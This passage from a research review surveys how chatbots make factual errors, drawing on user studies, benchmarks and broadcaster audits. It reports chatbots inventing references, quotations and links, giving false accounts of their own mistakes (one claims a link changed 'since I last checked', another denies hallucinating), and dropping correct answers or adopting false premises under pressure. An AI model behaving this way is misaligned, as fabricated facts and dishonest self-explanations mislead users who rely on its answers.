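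An older study shows how much complaints depend on which kinds of fault a researcher includes. In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked users to go through their recent chats and mark unsatisfactory answers. After removing unsuitable data, they had 377 such answers from 94 people. All the answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Users could give several reasons for marking each answer.

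| Reason for dissatisfaction | Share of all reasons | Average severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what the user wanted | 32% | 5.6 |
| Too general, unoriginal or lacking information | 20% | 5.1 |
| Unsuitable format, length or tone | 20% | 6.1 |
| False, outdated or inconsistent information | 16% | 6.5 |

The remaining reasons were refusals, opaque reasoning and ethical problems. Users complained more often about general or thin answers than about inaccurate ones, much as oversimplification ranked first in Zhan and colleagues' survey, but inaccurate answers annoyed them more. The accuracy category again combines outdated and fabricated answers, and a chatbot's lack of recent information could also count as a refusal, so the study has no separate share for either kind.

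Users who rated their knowledge of language models highly gave accuracy as a reason more often than those with little knowledge (17 percent against 12 percent), perhaps because they notice more false statements. The abstract mistakenly reverses the two groups. People with little knowledge complained more often that answers were too general, which users can notice without consulting an outside source.

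### Users who question the chatbot

Chat logs record what people do when they notice an error. For the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) searched a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The search was for exchanges in which the user objected to an error and then had to object again. Erdal found 24 and analysed six in detail. This selection favours errors that the chatbot failed to correct, so it cannot show how often objecting gets an error corrected.

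In one of the six, a user noticed that GPT-4 had given the asteroid Perdix's number as 11195 instead of 8758. The chatbot accepted the correction, and the user asked whether it had hallucinated. The chatbot denied this and blamed an error in the information provided. The user insisted that AI hallucination was widely known, but then asked where the chatbot had found the wrong information. This user knew the technical term for the error but still asked a question that would make sense for a database. They also expected the chatbot to explain its mistake accurately, even though they considered it unreliable.

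Such an account can suggest the wrong kind of error. Another user asked GPT-3.5 for the page with drivers for an Acer laptop and received three broken links in a row. After the third, the chatbot replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked". That explanation would make sense coming from a person, but Erdal points out that the model had never checked any link. A user who believed the explanation would think the page had moved and look for its new address, although the model may well have made up the original one.

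Erdal argues that a chatbot's explanations of its earlier text mirror the user's question. A user who asks for a reason gets one, whether or not the model has any record of why it produced that text. The chatbot can therefore appear to support the user's folk theory.

### What each theory predicts

Five folk theories recur in this material. The table shows what each would lead a person to expect and do. These links are inferences from the theories. Shoufan and Esmaeil, for example, did not report whether students who explained errors differently used different checks.

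| Folk theory | Wrong answers it predicts | Check or remedy it suggests | What that check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It looks answers up in a database | Outdated entries, and inventions where an entry is missing | Look for a newer source, and verify answers on obscure subjects | Inventions on well-known subjects |
| The program has a bug | Any kind, without a pattern | Try again, start a new chat or wait for an update | Errors the model repeats |
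| The prompt was bad | Imprecise or irrelevant answers | Rewrite the question | Outdated or fabricated answers to clear questions |
| It matches patterns in text | Plausible fabrications | Look up the facts and sources outside the chat | Outdated facts that have real sources |
| It has a mind and lies | Fabrications that seem to serve a purpose | Ask whether it is telling the truth | Errors it has no apparent motive for, and false explanations |

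The pattern-matching theory describes the mechanism best, but someone with the cruder database theory may be quicker to look for a newer census.

Blaming the prompt works well for one kind of error. In the study by Kim, Lee and colleagues, users rated making a more specific request as the most effective of the main tactics, at 6.0 out of 10. But asking for more precision can also turn an imprecise answer into a fabricated one. If a chatbot answers "about 300,000" to a question about a city's population and the user demands an exact figure, a model that doesn't have one may make one up, and the new answer will look better and be harder to check. Blaming the prompt can also lead users to blame themselves for an invented source when their question was clear.

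The bug theory has something to recommend it too, because starting again sometimes helps. Its weakness is the assumption that errors are departures from normal working. The model produces right and wrong answers by the same process, so a user who waits for a repair may trust the next version too much. (A few of the students thought that newer models hallucinate less, which may be true without making a given answer safe.)

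It is hard to tell how many people believe that chatbots lie. Massenon and colleagues included "bot is lying" among their search terms, but a reviewer may use the phrase loosely, as people do when they say a bathroom scale lies. Someone who means it literally would look for a motive. They might distrust a chatbot's praise for its maker's products but accept its figure for a city's population, because they see no reason for it to lie about that.

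### Asking the same model again

Several of these theories lead users to check the chatbot's answers by questioning it further. Of the students' 96 usable comments on recognising hallucinations, 46 percent described verification. About 30 percent of those, or some 13 comments, described checking with the same model. Students repeated the question and compared the answers, or asked the model to elaborate, name its source or state its confidence. One reasoned that if the answer changes each time, the model is probably "guessing rather than recalling accurate knowledge".

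If a chatbot gives two different populations for the same city in the same year, at least one is wrong, but matching answers can also be wrong. A model that learned the old census count may return 318,500 every time, and the answer "about 300,000" may be just as consistent. Fabricated answers can also recur. If a model gives the same invented figure in 80 percent of new chats, three attempts will all return it about 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

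Erdal's examples show that asking again can produce the same error or a different one. One user asked GPT-3.5 about *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a real Canadian case in which a patient won the right to refuse treatment. The chatbot described a woman sterilised without her consent. When the user repeated the name of the case in the same chat, it gave the same description. In a new chat, it described a 17-year-old with cancer whose parents refused blood transfusions. Anyone comparing the two chats would have seen that something was wrong, but neither chat described the case correctly.

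In another exchange, GPT-3.5 quoted lines about Olympic victors, attributed them to a section of Pausanias' *Description of Greece*, and supplied a working link. The user opened the link and found a passage about temple sculptures instead. When the user asked again, and then asked for the full text of the section, the chatbot gave the same quotation at greater length each time. This consistency made the misattribution look more reliable.

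Repeating a question in the same chat, rather than in a new one, is not an independent test. The chatbot processes the earlier conversation along with each new question, so its first answer can influence its second. Asking "are you sure?" also hints that the answer may be wrong. In an experiment by Pütz and Esposito that Erdal describes, a chatbot said that 9791 was not a prime number. When challenged, it said that the number was prime, and when challenged again, it returned to its first answer. 9791 is prime, so a user who challenged the chatbot a second time would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

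When a user tells a chatbot that it is wrong, it may make a series of guesses. One user quoted lines from the hymn "Babylon is Fallen" and rejected the title that GPT-3.5 offered. The chatbot then proposed two other wrong titles with no sign of doubt. When the user supplied the right title, GPT-3.5 replied that the lines were not from that hymn.

Users gave these tactics low ratings. In the data of Kim, Lee and colleagues, they rated repeating or slightly rewording a prompt 4.5 out of 10 for effectiveness, and clarification questions such as "are you sure?" 3.8, though only ten prompts were of that type. They were rating whether the tactic solved their problem, so repeating a prompt could get a low score even if it revealed that the chatbot was guessing. These models are also two or three years old. Current ones may change their answers less when challenged, but a consistent answer can still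 be out of date.

Asking again is most useful as a quick check for fabrication. The user can open a new chat, ask the question in neutral words and compare specific details such as names, dates and titles. If these differ, the user needs an outside source, because nothing in the two answers shows which one is right. Asking the chatbot for a source helps only if the user then opens it. If an answer is imprecise, a more specific question is a reasonable remedy as long as the user checks the added detail. Asking again can also correct an outdated answer if the chatbot searches the web this time, but the correction then comes from the new page rather than the repetition.

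Some of the Reddit users studied by Li, Ma and colleagues put the same question to several chatbots. This works much better for detecting fabricated sources than outdated answers. Two separately trained models are unlikely to invent the same source, but both may have learned a figure from the same old census.

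## Tests of models: what kinds of factual error they make

Researchers who test a model already have the right answers, so they can catch an invented figure that a user would accept. Many tests are closed-book, which means the model answers without searching the web (search adds errors of its own). These tests show how often models get facts wrong but much less about the kinds of error they make, because most graders only mark answers right or wrong and test designers usually leave out facts that change over time.

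### Checking an answer one fact at a time

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, sorted errors more thoroughly than most researchers. They collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models to 10,923 prompts in nine domains. For each domain, software split the answers into single facts, such as a reference, a package of ready-made code or a statement in a biography. A second program compared each fact with a source the researchers chose in advance. An answer's score is the share of its facts that the source does not support, so a biography with 20 statements, 5 of them unsupported, scores 25 percent. A model's score in a domain is the average over the prompts it answered.

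| Domain | Prompts | What the program checked against | GPT-4's unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 1,278 | The article | 3% |
| Packages used in Python code | 1,085 | The Python Package Index | 4% |
| Simplified texts | 1,000 | The original text | 5% |
| Biographies | 682 | Wikipedia | 13% |
| Counting and listing items | 1,014 | Fixed lists | 63% |
| Yes-or-no questions with a justification | 1,500 | Known answers | 86% |
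| References for false claims | 1,780 | The Semantic Scholar index | 33% |
| Lists with more items than exist | 1,084 | Fixed lists | 65% |
| Meetings between people who never overlapped | 1,500 | Whether the answer confirmed the meeting | Only 3 answers did |

These rates are out of date, since this GPT-4 model dates from early 2024. They were also not meant to represent ordinary use. In the last three domains, the model should have declined to answer. The yes-or-no questions were also designed to draw wrong answers. One set asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given university, and the right answer was always no. A model that said yes then had to name someone. When asked about Kentucky and the University of Pennsylvania, the model Mixtral named John Breckinridge, fabricating a fact about a real senator.

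Small differences in the table mean little because the checking programs also made mistakes. When Ravichander and colleagues checked 100 facts from summaries by hand, they agreed with the program on 91. The program's 9 percent error rate is higher than the 3 percent of facts it marked as unsupported for GPT-4.

### Where the wrong facts came from

Ravichander and colleagues then searched training text for the origin of the errors. They classed an error as type A if the text contained the right fact, type B if it contained a wrong fact or one that was right only in its original context, and type C if it contained neither. An error can be both A and B if the text contained both versions.

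| Errors traced | Rule for sorting them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Package names missing from the index | Type B if the name appears in the training text | 38 to 72 percent type B, depending on the model |
| Senators' universities | Type A if a Wikipedia article with the right university is in the text | Type A common in the Llama models |
| Impossible meetings | Type A if the text gives both people's dates, B if one document names both people, C if either person's dates are missing | Type B rare |

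Ravichander and colleagues traced only some of the errors and used a different rule for each group, so there is no overall split between types A, B and C. The evidence is also weaker for most models than for OLMo, whose developers disclosed its training text. For the Llama and GPT models, the researchers had to search public text collections instead. For OLMo, they found 28 of 73 missing package names (38 percent) in the actual training text.

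The package names show that these origins match only loosely the kinds of error a user meets. Some names belonged to packages that programmers no longer maintain, so the answer is outdated. Others came from private projects, so they appeared in the training text even though no public package with that name ever existed. Still others are hardly errors. The published examples include "your_module", an obvious placeholder, and "rest_framework", which programmers type to load a well-known package that the index lists under a longer name.

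Outdated answers are usually type B, because an old census count that was right in a document from the census year becomes wrong when given without its date. The same answer is also type A if the training text contained the newer figure. Type C errors are mostly fabrications. Any kind of error can be type A, since a model trained on text that gives 347,200 may still answer "about 300,000", 318,500 or an invented number. Of the Llama-2 answers discussed earlier, naming Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain would be type B, and naming Bilić as the coach of NK Lokomotiva would probably be type C. Naming Toshiba as Dynabook's owner would be both A and B if the training text mentioned the sale to Sharp.

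In newer models, most errors on well-documented facts seem to resemble type A. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without access to the training text. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction. For example, a model might have to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as known only if the model usually got all four questions right.

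By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent immediately, and 11 to 12 percent even when they could reason before answering. More than 70 percent of the facts that GPT-5.2 did not know were facts it had stored. (Because one failed question out of four is enough, these figures are higher than the share of single questions a model would get wrong.)

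The models had stored nearly all of the obscure facts but recalled them much less often than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3 percent of the stored obscure facts and 84.6 percent of the stored popular ones. Some students in the previous section thought that a chatbot invents an answer when its database has no entry. They would be right to distrust answers on obscure subjects, but these models had usually stored the relevant facts.

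### Wrong answers and declined answers

A model that is unsure can decline to answer, and a test that counts only right answers penalises this as much as an error. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, therefore count the two separately. They put 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, to 36 models and told each model to answer only if it was confident. Another model graded every answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Two of the scores are:

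Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. In November 2025, GPT-5 had a rate of 81 percent. It answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the rest, or about 49 percent of all questions. The best net score at the time was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. Only three models scored above 0, which is what a model would score by declining every question.

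Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis, the evaluation company where Jackson and colleagues work, keeps the results up to date. The best net score on its *AA-Omniscience* page was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in a later edition, for GPT-6 Astra. In the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, the best score is 54. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is larger than the rise in the best score.

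The leading models differ in how often they decline to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. These figures imply that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and about 5 percent incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but its net score of 46 means it got about 22 percent wrong. Excluding partial and declined answers, about 7 percent of Gemini's answers and 24 percent of Claude's were wrong. Someone who switches from one to the other would need to change how often they check its answers.

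Other scores combine wrong answers and unattempted questions into one number. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up a widely used OpenAI test and reduced it from 4,326 questions to 1,000. It grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but ranks models by F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions a model got right and the share of attempted questions it got right. The best model in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6. A model would get that score if it attempted 80 of every 100 questions and got 50 right and 30 wrong, or if it attempted all 100 and got about 56 right and 44 wrong.

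Telling a model to decline when unsure also makes a difference, and ordinary users seldom do so. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) tested five open-weight models that were told only to answer accurately and concisely. Each of 142 questions had a full version and an incomplete one that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in 34 percent of the incomplete cases and answered the rest. The share of wrong answers rose from 39.1 percent for full questions to 52.0 percent for incomplete ones.

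Across both versions, 75.3 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, at 64 percent compared with 40 percent. But only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions noted that something was missing or stated what the model had assumed, such as which chief the question meant.

These error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions. Many of the specialist questions came from a test designed to trick models, and 14 questions referred to answer options that the models never received. Without those 14, the error rates were 34.1 and 48.8 percent. The finding about hedges is more useful here because it concerns what a user would see, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. If a model is asked about one chief and names another chief's tribe, its answer is true of the other chief,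 so it isn't imprecise, outdated or fabricated in the usual way.

### Invented things and invented references

Fabrication is the easiest kind of error to isolate in a test. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked models about things that do not exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica" and a printer from the brand "JetPrintIMIO", so any description of them had to be fabricated. GPT-4o treated the invented thing as real in 42 percent of cases, the small model Mistral 7B in 86 percent, and Llama 3.1 405B in 7 percent.

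Llama had a low rate, but it also declined to answer 57 percent of ordinary questions with answers in Wikipedia, while GPT-4o declined 4 percent. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and users seldom ask about animals that a researcher has made up, so the rates don't measure how common fabrication is in everyday answers.

Checking chatbots' references is a more realistic test, since people do ask chatbots for them. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews in June 2025. They covered three mental disorders, from the widely studied major depressive disorder to the less-known body dysmorphic disorder. Each disorder was the subject of one general review and one on digital treatments. Linardon then looked for all 176 references in scholarly databases and, if necessary, in the journal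 issue.

| Disorder | References | Fabricated | Real, with errors in the details | Fabricated share of all faulty references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 (6%) | 23 | 15% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 17 | 50% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 24 | 37% |
| All three | 176 | 35 (20%) | 64 | 35% |

The last column is one of the few places where an error share can be calculated. Most of the faulty references led to a real publication but had a wrong year, volume, author or identifier. By the definitions used here they are imprecise, since a reader could still trace the source. (The study's abstract gives 20 accurate references for body dysmorphic disorder, but the detailed results give 10, which is the figure that fits the total.)

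Fabrication was about five times as common for the two less familiar disorders as for depression, which fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that obscure facts are harder to recall. The share of fabricated references was higher in the specialised review than in the general one for binge eating disorder (46 versus 17 percent), but lower for body dysmorphic disorder (24 versus 32 percent). Each of these percentages comes from a single review with 17 to 36 references, so repeating the prompt might give quite different numbers. The difference between depression and the other two disorders is more convincing because it rests on more references.

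Links were a poor guide to whether a reference was real. Of the fabricated references, 33 came with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to an article, and 21 of those DOIs were valid but led to an unrelated article. A user who checked only that the link worked would have accepted those 21, but could have caught them by comparing the title on the page with the title in the answer.

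Linardon also reports earlier work by Walters and Wilder, who found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4, but the two studies covered different topics. OpenAI has replaced all three models, and the newest ones may well fabricate fewer references. None of these rates includes misattribution. Linardon checked only whether the sources existed, and Ravichander and colleagues left misattribution to later research.

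### How answers go out of date

A model can give outdated answers even about changes that happened before its knowledge cutoff, because training makes frequent statements more probable than rare ones. Suppose a city published a new population estimate three months before the cutoff, and the training text contains the old census count on 200 pages and the new estimate on 5. If most of those pages give no date, the old count is likely to remain the more probable answer. A change of head of government in the same week is less likely to cause this error, because thousands of articles name the successor within days.

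The stated cutoff is the same for both facts, but the effective cutoff is earlier for the population. A subject's effective cutoff is the date up to which the model's answers on it are current. Old copies of web pages widen the gap between the two cutoffs, because a collection of recent web text can include pages that nobody has updated for years. This may be why Anthropic's "reliable" cutoff can fall before the end of the training data.

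Measured cutoffs can overstate how current a model's knowledge is for the same reason. *LLMLagBench* used questions about news events, which many people write about at once. A model that correctly answers questions about events in December 2024 may still have much older figures for small cities, discontinued products or local rules.

Poor recall may add to the problem. If few pages mention a newer fact, a model might store it but still produce the older, better-known one. The Toshiba answer would fit this explanation, which Calderon and colleagues could not test because they used only facts that do not change.

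Factuality tests commonly leave out questions about current or changing facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, limits its closed-book part to fixed facts and questions that state a date, such as who was US president in 1995. This keeps the answer key valid for years, but it removes the questions most likely to produce an outdated answer. In AA-Omniscience, fewer than 2 percent of the original questions first became answerable in 2025, the year the test came out. Sadi and colleagues planned 30 questions about events after the models' cutoffs but did not run them. Some tests do ask about current facts, but Haas and colleagues classify them as tests of how well a model uses search tools.

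Some researchers define hallucination in a way that excludes outdated answers. Bang and colleagues argue that an answer consistent with the training text is not a hallucination, even if it is wrong. One of their examples concerns the latest Summer Olympics. By their definition, a model whose training text ended before the 2024 Paris Games would be mistaken if it named Tokyo, but would not be hallucinating. A low "hallucination rate" under this definition may therefore not show whether a chatbot's facts are current.

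The best closed-book evidence on outdated answers comes from Pęzik and colleagues and from Elbadry and colleagues. Both groups chose questions about things that had changed, so their studies don't show what share of a chatbot's ordinary errors are outdated answers.

### Tests that can record an imprecise answer

Two of these tests have a separate grade for answers that are right but not precise enough. For an AA-Omniscience question about the energy content of a type of coke, to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Calderon and colleagues also mark answers as "partially" correct if they are right at a different level of detail. They leave these answers out when calculating accuracy because any weight would be arbitrary.

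| Test | Grades | An imprecise answer | An outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALoGEN | Supported or unsupported, for each fact | No separate grade | No separate grade |
| HalluLens, short questions | Correct, incorrect or declined | No separate grade | Not a hallucination by definition |
| SimpleQA Verified | Correct, incorrect or not attempted | Correct if a number falls within the accepted range | No separate grade |
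| AA-Omniscience | Correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted | Partially correct | No separate grade |
| Calderon and colleagues' test | Correct, incorrect, partially correct or other | Recorded, then left out of the accuracy figure | Changing facts excluded |

The original test required numbers to match to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues accept a range instead. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the reference answer is 33.7738, and anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct. This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4, so nearly two points of its apparent failure came from strict grading.

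A grader that accepts a range of values can also mark an invented figure correct, such as the population of 352,900, because it checks the number but not the source.

Partial answers seem rare in these tests. In the experiment by Calderon and colleagues, less than 5 percent of answers were partial or ungradable. But the researchers asked only for a single name, date or number, which leaves little room to oversimplify. A user who asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule gets several paragraphs, and the error may be an omitted exception. HALoGEN includes long answers, but Ravichander and colleagues note that their scores don't measure whether an answer is complete, so the omission would not lower the chatbot's score.

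## Audits of chatbots that search the web

The popular chatbots can now search the web, so closed-book tests cover only part of what users see. To audit chatbots that search, researchers question the products themselves and have journalists, specialists or other models judge the answers. Audits have found that search prevents many errors about recent events, but that chatbots also give outdated answers with working links and cite pages that don't support their answers. Few auditors count these kinds of error separately.

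### The broadcasters' audit

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest audits. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They called a problem significant if it had a material effect on the answer, for example by misleading the reader about a fact.

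By that standard, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 percent), followed by problems with accuracy (20 percent) and missing context (14 percent). An answer could have more than one kind of problem.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts, excluding quotations | Quotations, in answers that had them | Missing context |
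|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

Sourcing problems were the most common type only because of Gemini. For the other three assistants combined, significant sourcing and factual problems were equally common, at 18 percent each. Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems of the four but the fewest factual problems, so an assistant's sourcing record is a poor predictor of its factual accuracy.

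In 54 percent of its answers, Gemini credited a broadcaster or another source in words but linked to a different outlet or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent. The wording of the questions may be part of the cause, since each began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU suspects that Gemini followed this request only superficially. If so, users who don't ask for a particular outlet would see fewer of these errors.

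These rates are also a year and a half old, and newer models have replaced the ones behind them. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds. The ratings themselves varied a good deal, from 26 percent of answers at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another. Differences between languages may explain some of that, and so may stricter or more lenient journalists. (The EBU also campaigns for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work, so it has an interest in the result.)

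### What the accuracy figure combines

On its web page about the audit, the EBU describes the accuracy problems as "hallucinated and/or outdated information", so the 20 percent includes both kinds. The full report calls outdated information one of the most common accuracy problems but gives no separate figure for it.

A companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), divides failures into finer categories than most research on models does, and illustrates each with one or two answers from the audit.

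| Failure in the toolkit | Example | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | ChatGPT: poultry must stay indoors in Shropshire and parts of Dorset | Fabricated |
| Out-of-date information | Copilot: NATO has 30 members and Sweden has not joined | Outdated |
| Lack of fidelity to the source | Gemini: US tariffs covered "fentanyl-related items", when the cited page described the tariffs as a punishment over fentanyl trafficking | Misattributed |
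| Missing detail | ChatGPT: climate change intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events, when scientists had examined only 29 of them | Imprecise |
| Invented links | ChatGPT: addresses of articles by the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that do not exist | Fabricated |

The toolkit gives no frequencies, so the audit doesn't show what share of errors each of these kinds makes up. Its first example also shows how hard it is to classify errors. ChatGPT said Shropshire had an order to keep birds indoors, but the BBC journalist noted that there was none on the day it answered. If the county had such an order earlier, the answer was outdated rather than fabricated. The cited article didn't mention the order, so it couldn't show which kind of error this was.

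### How a search ends in an outdated answer

In May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in Swedish who the pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April and been succeeded by Leo XIV. According to the EBU, the source ChatGPT cited had the correct information. ChatGPT also cited Wikipedia's article about Yle, which was irrelevant. Most likely, the twelve years of text about Pope Francis in the model's training data outweighed the page it had just retrieved. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and then gave the date of his death.

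Copilot's error about bird flu came instead from an outdated source. It told the BBC that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, which agreed with the BBC article it cited, but that article was from 2006 and almost 20 years old. The NATO answer in the table has the same cause, since Copilot accurately repeated a Canadian news story from 2023.

Telling users to "check the source" helps with only one of these two routes to an outdated answer. Opening the link would have exposed the mistake about the pope. With the vaccine trial, the advice could have backfired, because a user who found the sentence in the linked article would have felt reassured unless they also checked the article's date.

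Yle's journalists also noticed that assistants often combine articles published at different times. When asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, several assistants mentioned an early estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that this was a forecast to which the US Geological Survey had given a 35 percent probability. A reader who saw it beside a later death toll could easily mistake it for a count of actual deaths.

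Leaving sourcing aside, 47 percent of the answers to the earthquake question had a significant problem. Only "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a higher rate, at 48 percent. The lowest rates were for the questions about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup (9 percent) and where Elon Musk is from (14 percent). With about 90 answers to each question, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

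The EBU concludes that assistants struggle with fast-moving stories, which is probably right, but the ranking doesn't separate speed from other difficulties. The answer to whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator (40 percent) doesn't change from week to week, but giving it takes judgement and careful attribution. The same is true of the trade-war question, while the World Cup question needs only a number. "Who is the Pope?" is a fairer comparison because it is as simple as the World Cup question and its answer had just changed. It is in neither the published six worst questions nor the six best, so its rate must lie between 18 and 38 percent. That is higher than the rate for Musk's origins, though perhaps not by much.

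### Quotations and citations

Quotations are a good test for fabrication because the words are either in the source or not. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 percent had a significant problem with the quotations. This figure again covers several kinds of error, and one answer could contain more than one. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer included two quotations that appear to be invented, one credited to a trade union and the other to the city council. A third was a reworded version of a real statement by the union's general secretary. In another answer, ChatGPT correctly quoted a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal but credited it to President Zelensky.

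The reworded quotation is arguably the least harmful of these errors, because "drastic pay reductions" and "savage pay cuts" mean much the same. It would also be the hardest for a reader to notice, since searching for the speaker and subject would turn up a real interview.

The sourcing score also combines three problems that a user would want to distinguish. Some answers, including 42 percent of Gemini's, had no link to a specific page. These answers may be true, but the user has no source to check. Others linked to a real page that didn't contain the claim (misattribution), and others linked to pages that had never existed. Three of the four assistants gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK invented links to its own site, and NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted the articles.

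Misattribution can also hide a fabrication. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave precise figures and cited two sources, but many of the figures were in neither. The journalist could tell that the citations were wrong, but found it nearly impossible to tell whether the figures were too. They might have come from a third page or old training text, or been made up. Any count of "unsupported" claims will include true statements with the wrong link.

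Chatbots could also list many sources but use few of them. Perplexity gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT nine links in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The answer referred to only three of them, and the rest included a 2012 article about mumps. Yle's journalists called such references "ceremonial citations". Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take hours, which few users would spend.

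Fifteen percent of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content introduced a significant inaccuracy while citing it. These errors affect what readers think of the named source as well as the chatbot.

### Answers in place of refusals

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, counting the extra questions about local news that some broadcasters added. At least one of those refusals was for a reason other than doubt, as Copilot called a Norwegian abuse case "off-limits". In the BBC's earlier round, the refusal rate was 3 percent. The EBU also cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that chatbots left 31 percent of its questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted web search.

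A chatbot that can't search the web might decline a question about last week and explain that its training text ended earlier. Search seems to have removed this useful warning, because a chatbot that searches nearly always finds some page to base an answer on, even if the page is old or about something else.

The journalists complained that the answers didn't express uncertainty either. For example, RTP asked why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. A faulty spacecraft had extended their planned eight-day stay to nine months, but Gemini called the question a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction. It added, correctly, that no astronauts were stranded at the time, which would have made the denial more convincing.

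### A test on the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a Stanford-led team (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026. Each question had five possible answers and was about a detail in a BBC article published that day, in one of six languages. With search on, the chatbots chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, did so 96 percent of the time. On the questions from the US and Canada, turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. The chatbots still got 51 to 61 percent right, partly by guessing from what they knew of the subject.

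Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39 percent, the chatbot had found no sufficiently relevant page. In 33 percent, it had found a page on the right subject but with different details, and answered from that. In only 8 percent did the chatbot override what it had found, as ChatGPT seems to have done with the pope. Another 2 percent involved confusion about dates or outdated facts.

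Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' summary for general readers, gives an example of a chatbot taking a wrong answer from a related page. A BBC article in Hindi put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 percent. The chatbot found an English industry site that put it at 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10 percent. The citation supported that answer, but the chatbot had treated a figure with a different date and scope as the one the user had asked about.

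The 2 percent for outdated answers is almost certainly too low. Suzgun and colleagues point out that the larger group of answers from a neighbouring page often includes confusion about time. Their questions were also about that day's news, so a page from last year would more often be irrelevant than outdated. They had no category for fabrication, and the format left little room for it because the chatbots chose from five printed options. When the chatbots could answer one day's questions freely, accuracy fell by another 16 to 17 points, but the researchers did not sort those errors by cause.

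In a separate test, the researchers made one detail false in each of 100 questions, for example by crediting a figure to the wrong organisation. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20 percent. The correct information was available online, but chatbots that accepted the false detail tended to search for information that fitted it. People who misremember a news story may therefore get an answer that repeats their mistake and cites sources for it.

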